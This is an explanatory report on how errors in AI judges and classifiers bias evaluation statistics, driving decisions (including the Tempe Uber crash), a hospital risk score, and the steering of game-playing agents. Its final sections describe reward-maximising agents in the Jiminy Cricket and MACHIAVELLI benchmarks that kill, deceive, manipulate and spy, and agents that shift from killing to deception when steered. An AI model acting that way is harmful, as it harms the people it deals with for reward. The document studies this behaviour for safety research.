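The naive estimate ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence, and applying the same correction to both models more than doubled the error. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it accepted most of the wrong answers from both. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

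PPI++ picked the right model but overestimated its lead, and the interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler treats this as a sign that no method is reliable with such a poor judge. Chance may also have contributed. PPI++ gave a similar overestimate of +0.137 with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, and both estimates used gold labels from the same third of the questions. If Gemma happened to do unusually well on those questions, both estimates would be too high.

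### Warning signs before a comparison

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between the models, before trusting a corrected comparison. Both checks showed clear problems in biology. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers, with an interval that included zero, and 0.38 for Qwen's. The interval for the difference ran from −0.456 to −0.125, so the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

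When J is low, Rogan–Gladen becomes very unstable, while PPI++ gives the judge less weight and relies mainly on the human labels. If J clearly differs between two models, the evaluator shouldn't use the same error rates for both. But checking for a difference requires human labels for both models, which uses up much of the saving from sharing error rates.

A shared correction can pass these checks and still be wrong. In mathematics the two models were practically tied, with a true difference of +0.003. J was moderate for both, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. With Mistral Large, the shared correction still estimated the difference between the models at −0.089, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated it at −0.009.

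A classifier can also have the same J for two agents but different error rates. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95 for the first agent, while for the second its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.90. J is 0.85 for both. If both agents do harm in 5% of their actions, correcting the second agent's score with the classifier's error rates for the first gives an estimated harm rate of 10.9%.

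Something similar happened in Fiedler's engineering questions, where Mistral Large had a clearly lower specificity for Gemma's answers than for Qwen's (0.64 against 0.80), but a slightly higher sensitivity partly offset this in J. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 0.208 when the true lead was 0.012. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler recommends reporting both for each model.

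A naive comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large had a J below 0.2 for both models and greatly overestimated their accuracy. The two overestimates were almost equal, so the naive difference (+0.025) was close to the true one (+0.026), but the errors may not cancel for another pair of models.

Separate human labels for each agent are the safest solution, but they may not settle which agent is better. In the two-agent example, PPI++ with 1,000 human labels per agent would give a standard error of about 0.75 points for the gap. That is too large to establish a true gap of 1 point, but the evaluator would at least know that the ranking is uncertain.

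### Correcting a regression

Regressions that use a classifier's labels have the same problem, but with more variables. In 2023, Egami, Hinck and colleagues extended the method of adding back the error measured on human-labelled examples so that it works for regressions. They called this design-based supervised learning (DSL). *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) explains how it works.

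First, the researcher chooses at random which items people will label, and records each item's chance of selection. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the classifier's label and the other variables. The researcher trains it several times on different parts of the data, so that an item's own human label never influences its prediction. Finally, the human labels correct the predictions:

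corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

Items without a human label keep their prediction. Suppose people label a random tenth of the actions, and the model predicts 0.49 for every flagged action because about 49% of them are harmful. A harmful flagged action gets 0.49 if nobody labels it and 0.49 + (1 − 0.49) / 0.1, or 5.59, if somebody does. Since it has a 90% chance of getting 0.49 and a 10% chance of getting 5.59, its average is exactly 1, the label for a harmful action. The average for a harmless action is 0, which also matches its label.

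A regression on these corrected values therefore gives the right coefficients on average, even if the classifier's false alarms cluster in long sessions or in one agent's work. If the classifier's label is an explanatory variable, DSL corrects the averages from which the regression calculates its coefficients. Correcting the label alone isn't enough, because the regression also depends on how that variable combines with the others.

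Items can have different chances of being selected for human labelling. A researcher could have people label a random half of the flagged actions and a random 1% of the others, then divide by 0.5 for the flagged actions and 0.01 for the others. This finds more harmful actions per human label without the bias that the half-harmful calibration set caused in PPI. The method makes no assumption about the classifier's errors, but it needs correct human labels. If the labellers share a systematic mistake, the correction will reproduce it.

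*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* proposes a different method, maximum-likelihood adjustment, in which the researcher models how the classifier's label depends on the true label and on other variables, such as session length. For an item without a human label, the method includes both possible true labels, weighting each by its probability. It then finds the error rates and regression coefficients that make all the observed data most likely.

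The paper compared this method with three others in four sets of simulations. The simulated datasets contained 1,000 to 10,000 items, of which people had labelled 100 to 400, and the classifiers were only 72% to 74% accurate. The classifier measured an explanatory variable in two sets and the outcome in the other two. In each pair, one set had random errors and the other had errors related to another variable in the regression.

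Only maximum-likelihood adjustment gave estimates centred on the true value in all four sets. The naive estimate was biased in every set and had the wrong sign when errors in the explanatory variable were related to the outcome. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing human labels several times with plausible values, worked for explanatory variables but failed for outcomes.

These results show that even a poor classifier can be useful with the right error model. The correction can fail if false alarms depend on session length but the error model omits it. In the hardest case, with related errors in the outcome, maximum-likelihood adjustment was much more precise than human labels alone only in the large datasets. The simulations didn't include DSL. It doesn't need a correct error model, so it is the safer default when the researcher controls which items people label. Maximum likelihood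 uses the data more fully if the error model is right.

The same paper reviewed 48 studies, published from 2013 to 2021, that used machine learning to classify text. Of these, 85% reported measures such as precision, but only 19% explicitly acknowledged that the classifier mislabelled texts, and only one corrected for it. In the paper's example, Google's Perspective classifier detected toxicity in 448,000 news comments with 92% accuracy but wrongly flagged comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity more often than others. A regression using its labels found that toxic comments received slightly fewer likes, while one using human labels found no detectable relationship.

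The paper advises researchers to analyse the human labels first. If those labels answer the question, the classifier is unnecessary, as the LLM hacking study also suggests. Otherwise, researchers can use the same labels to correct the classifier.

### Keeping the probabilities

A language model can give a probability for each category instead of a single label. Most researchers keep only the most likely category, which treats a text with a 51% chance of being opinion the same as one with a 99% chance. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether keeping the probabilities improves a corrected regression.

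Wang and Li used three collections of about 3,000 to 4,300 texts each, covering opinion in news sentences, hate speech in online comments and types of protest event. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B gave probabilities for every text. For each collection, Wang and Li then drew 2,000 random samples of 100 to 450 human-labelled texts and compared the corrected regressions with one that used human labels for all the texts.

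Probabilities did better than single labels in all nine combinations of model and collection with a correction, but in only five without one. With a correction, they reduced the typical error of the coefficients by 3% to 21% for ordinary PPI and by 1% to 4% for DSL. The gain was smaller for DSL because DSL already learns how much weight to give the model's labels.

The results also confirm that ordinary PPI can be worse than using the human labels alone. With single labels, this happened for all three models on both the comments and the protest events. DSL with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine combinations, with a mean squared error 15% to 38% lower.

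For news sentences and protest events, keeping the probabilities reduced the number of human labels that DSL needed by roughly 6% to 12% at small sample sizes. The reduction for hate speech was smaller and sometimes close to zero. These gains are modest but require no extra human work. The probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as they help predict the human labels. For example, among news sentences that a model had labelled as opinion, human raters tended to agree with that label more often when the model gave it a higher probability.

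### Working with few or no human labels

Error rates estimated from very few human labels can be far from the truth. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by restricting the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate to plausible ranges before estimating the failure rate by maximum likelihood. In their experiments, each range was a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% probability of containing the true value given the human labels. The method therefore still needs some human labels, although a researcher could base the ranges on other knowledge of the judge.

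Setting these limits lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, compared with methods that set none. When human labels were scarce, estimating separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%.

Restricting the error rates to ranges introduces some bias if a range excludes the true value. When failures are rare, the range for the false positive rate matters most. At a failure rate of 5%, a small mistake in the false positive rate causes about 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity. If the error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values, more data reduces the variance but not the bias, so the unrestricted method eventually does better. Shen and colleagues' ranges get narrower as human labels accumulate, but their proofs don't cover ranges estimated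 from the same labels.

Without human labels, limits on the error rates give only a range for the true rate. Suppose the evaluator in the running example knows only that sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.94 and 0.96. The naive rate of 9.25% is then consistent with a true rate from 3.7% to 6.5%. Egami and Shin describe recent work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that derives such ranges for panels of language models without assuming anything about how the models' errors are related.

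Egami and Shin's own method gives a single answer without human labels, but it needs at least three imperfect labellers and the strong assumption that their errors are independent once the true label is known. Three labellers who each say "harmful" or "harmless" can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven can vary freely. If the assumption holds, those seven frequencies determine the seven unknowns, which are the true rate of harm and the sensitivity and specificity of each labeller. The researcher also has to assume that at least one labeller flags harmful actions more often than harmless ones, since otherwise the two classes could be swapped.

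Once the error rates have been estimated, the method converts each label with a single-item version of the Rogan–Gladen formula, combines the converted labels across labellers, and uses the result in a regression. Combining labellers reduces the effect of small mistakes in the estimated error rates.

Language models used as labellers are unlikely to make independent errors, so Egami and Shin require independence only among items with similar observed features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical summary of the text's meaning. For example, if all three models make more errors on long texts, including length in the analysis can account for this. With more than three labellers, a researcher can test whether the labels are consistent with the assumption. Egami and Shin report that the method performed well on real data where the assumption held only approximately.

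Shared errors that the observed features don't explain remain a serious problem. In the extreme case, three models that made exactly the same mistakes as the running classifier would always agree. The method would estimate that all three were perfect and that the harm rate was 9.25%. A person who checked a few dozen of the flagged actions would notice the problem, because about half of the flags are false.

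## How perception errors lead to wrong decisions in driving and health care

When a label triggers an action, what matters is whether an error changes the decision, and how much the wrong decision costs.

Suppose harm will occur with probability p unless someone intervenes, and that intervening prevents it. The intervention is needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a needless intervention. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed intervention. Intervening is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

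p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If failing to brake is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, a car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 1%.

### Which errors change a decision

The table shows three errors in estimating the probability of a collision, with the threshold at 1%. The loss from one needless braking counts as one unit.

| True probability | Estimated probability | What the car does | Expected cost of the error |
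|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | Brakes, correctly | 0 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | Wrongly drives on | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5% | Wrongly drives on | 49 |

Only the second error changes the decision, although it is one percentage point and the first is 50. Even so, the second error does little harm on average, because braking and driving on are almost equally good choices near the threshold. The expected loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by C_false + C_miss. The worst errors are therefore those that make a very dangerous situation look safe.

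A yes-or-no label leaves less room to account for how bad each kind of error is. In the running example, 48.6% of flagged actions and about 0.55% of unflagged ones are harmful. Blocking only the flagged actions is the best policy if the threshold lies between these figures, which happens when a missed harm is between about 1.06 and 180 times as bad as a needless block. If a missed harm is worse than that, blocking every action is better, and the label doesn't help.

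The same pattern appears when a car estimates distances. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple braking controller that calculates how hard the car must brake to stop short of each object in its path. The controller takes the largest of these figures and slows the car if it is at least 1 m/s², or brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². At 54 km/h, a stationary object 33 metres away requires about 3.4 m/s², and one 31 metres away requires about 3.6 m/s². A two-metre error can therefore turn slowing down into hard braking. Mistaking 20 metres for 10 doesn't change the decision, because both distances require hard braking, and neither does missing a second object when the first already requires hard braking.

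### Why the car in Tempe braked too late

In the Tempe crash, wrong labels affected the decision by changing where the software expected the pedestrian to go. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph.

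| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
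| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was walking across the road.

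Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted the crossing. By default, it didn't predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk, and it could do so only from the movement of someone it had continuously labelled a pedestrian. Yet Uber's test drivers said they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber trained them for it.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 22 metres from her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², so the car would have needed nearly 27 metres to stop. The brakes were capable of about 9 m/s², which would have stopped the car in about 21 metres if they had reached full force at once.

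Instead, the software held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software still could not prevent the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

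Uber's design relied on a human operator to take over in an emergency. If an attentive operator catches most of the software's misses, each miss does less harm on average, so the threshold for automatic braking can be higher. But the operator in this crash was streaming a television show on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had therefore underestimated how much harm a miss would do, as well as how likely one was.

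After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber changed several things at once, the simulation doesn't show how much each change helped. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it had also lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

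Volvo, the car's manufacturer, also simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that a simpler system could have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

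### When seeing more leads to a worse decision

Acting on part of the evidence can be worse than ignoring it and choosing a cautious default. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a car that may move into a truck's lane. The truck hides another vehicle about to cut into the same lane 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes.

When the truck brakes, a safe lane change is worth 1, an unsafe one is worth −1, and staying in lane is worth 0. If staying in lane counts as the intervention, staying when a change would be safe and changing when it would be unsafe each lose 1 relative to the correct choice. The car should therefore stay in lane when the probability of a hidden vehicle cutting in is above 50%.

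A car that sees the truck brake but still assumes a 15% risk will change lanes. Its true expected loss is then 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Since the truck brakes 10% of the time, the average loss over all situations is 0.02. A car that ignores the truck does better, because its best choice is always to stay in lane, where it loses nothing. Seeing the truck brake therefore has a value of −0.02 unless the car also updates its risk estimate correctly. Xu proves that observing something and correctly updating the probabilities never makes the expected result worse.

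This result depends on the assumed losses. If an unsafe lane change lost 10 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 9%, and even a car that wrongly estimated the risk at 15% would stay in lane. A lower threshold can therefore make some errors harmless, but the car would also miss more safe lane changes.

In Tempe, Uber's software also used only part of the evidence, since it ignored the woman's earlier positions each time it relabelled her. But its default was incautious, because it ignored an unidentified object unless the object was directly in the car's path. Uncertainty about what she was therefore didn't make the car slow down.

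### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Uber's software detected the woman and mislabelled her, but some detectors miss pedestrians altogether. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. With a confidence threshold of 0.25 (the score a detection needs to count), the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average.

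The error was differential, since the miss rate also depended on people's posture and orientation and on which body parts were hidden. The detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the car, and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so missing them is more likely to lead the car to a wrong decision. People standing with their legs together, who may be waiting to cross, were missed 6.8 points more often than those with their legs apart or bent. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle, as a parked car can, raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 4.7 points for hiding an eye, an ear or the nose.

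These gaps had the same direction among people who appeared larger in the image, who were usually closer to the car. Better detectors tended to have smaller gaps. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of pedestrians and had the smallest gaps on average.

The confidence threshold also affects how many pedestrians a detector misses. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased F2DNet's overall miss rate from 11.4% to 39.5%. The gap in miss rates between people seen from the side and people facing the car grew from 2.4 to 5.8 percentage points. A developer who raises the threshold to avoid needless braking may therefore put some pedestrians at more risk than others.

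Khoshkdahan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which detectors missed children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Other studies they cite found that detectors missed women slightly more often than men, and had lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light.

These figures don't measure crash rates. The test with 195,000 pedestrians used single images, but a car's camera captures the same person in many frames, so the system may still detect them in time. A miss also has no effect if the person is far from the car's path.

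### Measuring errors by their effect on the plan

Some researchers therefore score perception by how its errors affect driving. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a metric that separates safe misdetections from unsafe ones and counts only visible objects with a significant effect on the car's plan. The paper criticises an existing metric for penalising errors in a pedestrian's orientation as heavily as errors in a trailer's. A pedestrian takes up nearly the same space whichever way they face, but a trailer at a different angle might block a lane.

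Pham and colleagues use a similar idea while the car is driving. Their method first runs a detector on a low-resolution image. It then adds an imaginary object at different places on the road and checks whether the planned action would change. It examines at high resolution only the places where the action would change and any detected objects responsible for the current action. It can therefore find an important object that the first pass missed.

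On three driving datasets, the method chose the same action as a detector using the whole high-resolution image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while using about a quarter of the pixels. These percentages make the method look better than it is, because most frames need no braking. In the harder frames, where the car had to brake and the first pass had missed the most important object, the method agreed with the high-resolution detector 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% for a detector that used a medium-resolution image.

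But the high-resolution detector can also miss objects, even when it looks in the right place. Among objects that required braking and that the first pass had missed, the new method found 85% to 97% of those the high-resolution detector could recognise, but only 41% to 75% of all such objects. For pedestrians and cyclists, the range was 24% to 45%.

Whether the method improves decisions depends on how bad each kind of error is. On one dataset, Argoverse 2, it missed about 4 more of every 100 episodes that required braking than the high-resolution detector did, but caused roughly 11 fewer needless brakings. That is an improvement only if a missed episode is less than about three times as bad as a needless braking, and missing a pedestrian is surely worse than that. The disadvantage nearly disappeared when Pham and colleagues tuned the braking thresholds separately for each system. The method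 then missed 25 episodes and the high-resolution detector missed 24, with no significant difference in needless braking.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A classifier that predicts its label well can still cause wrong decisions if the label is a poor measure of what matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the hospital risk score described earlier, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its extra-care programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

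The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An audit comparing predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this difference in spending, more accurate cost predictions would not have closed the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same predicted cost.

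To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, without using race. The models differed only in the outcome they learned to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
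| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, to 26.7%. The larger increase mentioned earlier, from 17.7% to 46.5%, came from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. That simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a model can't know in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

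Total cost could be a reasonable label if the programme's only aim were to save money, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes mainly prevent health crises and increase some other kinds of spending. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. But at the same risk score, Black patients also had worse results on blood pressure and on blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so the finding doesn't depend on diagnoses alone.

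Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

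## Classifiers that steer an agent's choice of action

A braking system chooses between a few responses, but a general agent has to choose from many possible actions at every step. A classifier can steer the agent's choice by making some actions less attractive.

Many game-playing agents use Q-learning, in which the agent estimates a value, Q, for each action it could take. Q is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action. Policy shaping adjusts the agent's choice directly and leaves the rewards alone. The text-game agent described earlier, from Hendrycks and colleagues, did this by subtracting a penalty from the value of any action its classifier flagged:

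Q′ = Q − γ · 1[score > τ]

The bracket equals 1 if the score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the penalty. The agent chose each action with probability proportional to e^Q, so a penalty of 10 made a flagged action about 22,000 times less likely relative to unflagged ones. If the classifier flags every available action, the penalties cancel out and the agent chooses as if there were no classifier.

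Reward shaping instead subtracts points from the reward after the agent takes a flagged action. The agent has to do the harmful thing, perhaps many times, before it learns to avoid it. (A later section covers training on a classifier's verdicts.)

A third method mixes two sets of probabilities when an already trained agent acts:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

Here π(a) is the chance of taking action a, and α sets how much influence the classifier has. Suppose an agent would attack a guard 90% of the time, and the classifier's probabilities give the attack 2%. With α at 0.5, the agent attacks 46% of the time. Under policy shaping with a penalty of 10, it would attack about 0.04% of the time, provided the classifier flagged the attack.

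Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced policy shaping in *Policy Shaping* (2013) as a way to learn from unreliable human teachers. A teacher labels the agent's actions "right" or "wrong", and the agent weights the labels by how reliable they are. If the labels are correct 80% of the time, one "right" label makes an action 80% likely to be the best one, and three make it 98.5% likely. When a simulated teacher's labels were correct only 55% of the time, policy shaping scored 0.16 in a small version of the game Frogger and reward shaping scored 0.03, where 0 means the labels didn't help. Reward shaping could also trap the agent in endless loops.

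Counting labels works here because the simulated teacher's mistakes were random. A fixed classifier usually gives the same action the same label every time, so three labels for an action are no more informative than one.

### The Jiminy Cricket experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues made the first clean measurement of how a moral classifier's errors affect behaviour. They used their set of 25 games, called Jiminy Cricket. A team of students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' original source code and marking every morally significant event. They graded harm to others from 1 (such as being rude) to 3 (such as killing). An agent's immorality score is the sum of these grades over an episode of up to 100 actions.

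These annotations also provided an oracle, an error-free stand-in for the classifier, so the researchers could vary the quality of the labels without changing the agent or the action rule.

| Method | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, learned classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Reward shaping, learned classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
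| Reward shaping, oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |

With policy shaping, the learned classifier reduced immorality by 1.23, about 41% of the oracle's reduction of 3.00.

The paper gives the fall from 3.13 to 1.90 as 64%, but it is 39%. The error may come from dividing the fall by the lower score instead of the higher one, which gives 65%. The same mistake could also explain why the paper gives the fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as 34%, when it is 26%. The text reports lower immorality in 23 of the 25 games, but the table shows it in 22.

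The improvement was also uneven. Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for just over half of the average fall in immorality. In the other 23 games, immorality fell by about 26%.

The classifier was trained on ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It was 90.4% accurate on ordinary test questions about everyday morality but 63.4% accurate on a harder test set, where guessing would give 50%. It rated an immoral action from the games above a harmless one 72.5% of the time.

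Such a weak classifier barely slowed the agent down because the agent could usually replace a wrongly flagged action with another harmless one. The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of harmless actions, which means an agent with 30 harmless actions to choose from loses about three. A false alarm hinders the agent much more when only one action will do.

The agents also had little progress to lose, since they completed less than 4% of each game. In the expert walkthroughs, which complete the games, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. A more capable agent would therefore face more conflicts between morality and the game's rewards, and the classifier would probably reduce its progress more.

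Better training alone might not close the gap to the oracle. The classifier saw only a short sentence such as "I take the lamp", which doesn't show whether the lamp belongs to someone else. It had also learned a different standard from the one used to score the agent. ETHICS labels whether a person clearly should not have done something and excludes scenarios on which people disagreed, but Jiminy Cricket counts even minor rudeness.

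The agent's behavior also depends on how the classifier's output is used. Even with perfect labels, reward shaping left an immorality score of 1.26, compared with 0.13 for policy shaping, probably because its 0.5-point penalty was too small to outweigh some of the games' rewards. However, reward shaping can take an action's consequences into account, while policy shaping requires judging the action in advance.

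### Why a hard threshold beat soft scores

Keeping a classifier's probabilities instead of single labels improved the corrected regressions described earlier, but it made the game-playing agent worse on both measures. When Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 10 times the classifier's score itself, which they called soft shaping, the agent had an immorality score of 2.42 and completed 3.08% of the game.

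The table uses an invented example to show why. It gives the chance of choosing each of three actions under soft shaping and under the threshold of 0.39.

| Action | Q | Classifier's score | Chance with soft scores | Chance with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and harmless | 3 | 0.30 | 18% | 73% |
| Pointless and harmless | 2 | 0.05 | 80% | 27% |
| Immoral | 4 | 0.60 | 2.4% | 0.01% |

Soft shaping penalises the useful action by 3 points and the pointless one by only 0.5, although both are harmless, so the agent follows the noise in the classifier's scores. Soft shaping also penalises the immoral action by 6 points instead of 10. The threshold ignores small differences between low scores and applies the full penalty to high ones.

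This doesn't show that thresholds are always better. The researchers tested only one form of soft shaping, and accurate probabilities would let an agent weigh how harmful each error would be, as in the earlier braking example. With a threshold, a tiny change in wording can also decide whether an action is banned. A smaller model trained on ETHICS assigned a 55% probability that advising a woman called Lauren to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong, but only 46% when the name was Ruth. With a threshold of 50%, an agent could give the advice to Ruth but not to Lauren.

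### Steering an agent that is already trained

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the mixing method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. They trained a separate agent to earn as many points as possible in each of ten games. They then used other games to train a classifier for each type of harm, and used these classifiers to steer the agents without retraining the agents. Unlike the Jiminy Cricket classifier, these classifiers take the scene as input as well as the action.

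The classifiers had a mean accuracy of 88.8% and a mean sensitivity (the share of harmful actions detected) of 89.6%. False alarms were common because most actions involve no harm of a given type. The killing classifier caught 94% of killings, but its published figures imply that only about 11% of the actions it flagged involved killing.

The next table shows how often the agents committed each type of violation, scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. Each figure in the last three columns comes from an agent steered away from only that type of violation.

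| Violation | Unsteered agent | Half classifier (α = 0.5) | Classifier only (α = 1) | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 101 | 50 | 30 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 75 | 47 | 29 |
| Non-physical harm | 185 | 89 | 59 | 16 |
| Deception | 142 | 79 | 65 | 34 |
| Stealing | 134 | 93 | 71 | 43 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 84 | 76 | 30 |
| Spying | 130 | 91 | 78 | 44 |
| Trespassing | 197 | 93 | 83 | 44 |
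| Unfairness | 172 | 100 | 90 | 23 |

(The table leaves out physical harm because the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for it.)

Steering reduced every type of violation, although the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant across the ten games. It also lowered the agents' average score from 29.7 to 15.6 with α at 0.5 and to 11.9 with α at 1.

False alarms don't explain most of this loss, because the oracle scored only 13.1. An agent with α at 1 ignores points altogether, so a score close to the random agent's 12.0 is not surprising. Ignoring points also explains some of the fall in violations, because the agent no longer commits violations to earn them.

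The random agent is therefore a fairer baseline for judging the classifiers. Against that baseline, the killing classifier achieved about 71% of the oracle's reduction, and the unfairness classifier, which was the least accurate at 67%, achieved about 13%. But the trespassing classifier achieved only 31% despite being 93.5% accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier will steer an agent.

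Some of the gap to the oracle may come from the way the agent turns scores into choices. Suppose a scene offers one harmful action and one harmless one, and the classifier gives them raw scores of +0.5 and −0.5. The ranking is correct, but converting the scores into probabilities still gives the harmful action a 27% chance. The agent would avoid the harm if it always took the action with the lowest score. Even the oracle can't avoid all harm, because some scenes offer only harmful options.

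Steering an agent away from one harm can push it towards another. In these games the alternative to killing someone is often to deceive them, and Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more. The agents with α set to 1 averaged 95 for all violations combined, hardly better than random, even though each did much better on the type it was avoiding.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method produces more ethical behaviour than the artificial conscience, an older method that applies policy shaping during training. With α at 0.5, their agents averaged 100 for all violations, compared with 106 for agents trained with the artificial conscience. But the agents trained with the artificial conscience kept 27.7 of the original 29.7 points, so that method seems better for anyone who also wants the agent to do its job. The main advantage of mixing is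 that a developer can change which harms the agent avoids without retraining it.

### How gaps in the labels become patterns of behaviour

If a classifier never learned that a type of action is wrong, an agent steered by it has no reason to avoid that type of action and will consistently fail to rule it out.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) looked for such gaps in the original MACHIAVELLI results. The agent with the artificial conscience did better than the ordinary agent in ten categories of harm but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. They suggest that the classifier's training data, the everyday moral judgements in ETHICS, may not clearly mark these behaviours as wrong. For example, MACHIAVELLI counts white lies and lies of omission as deception, but many people consider them acceptable.

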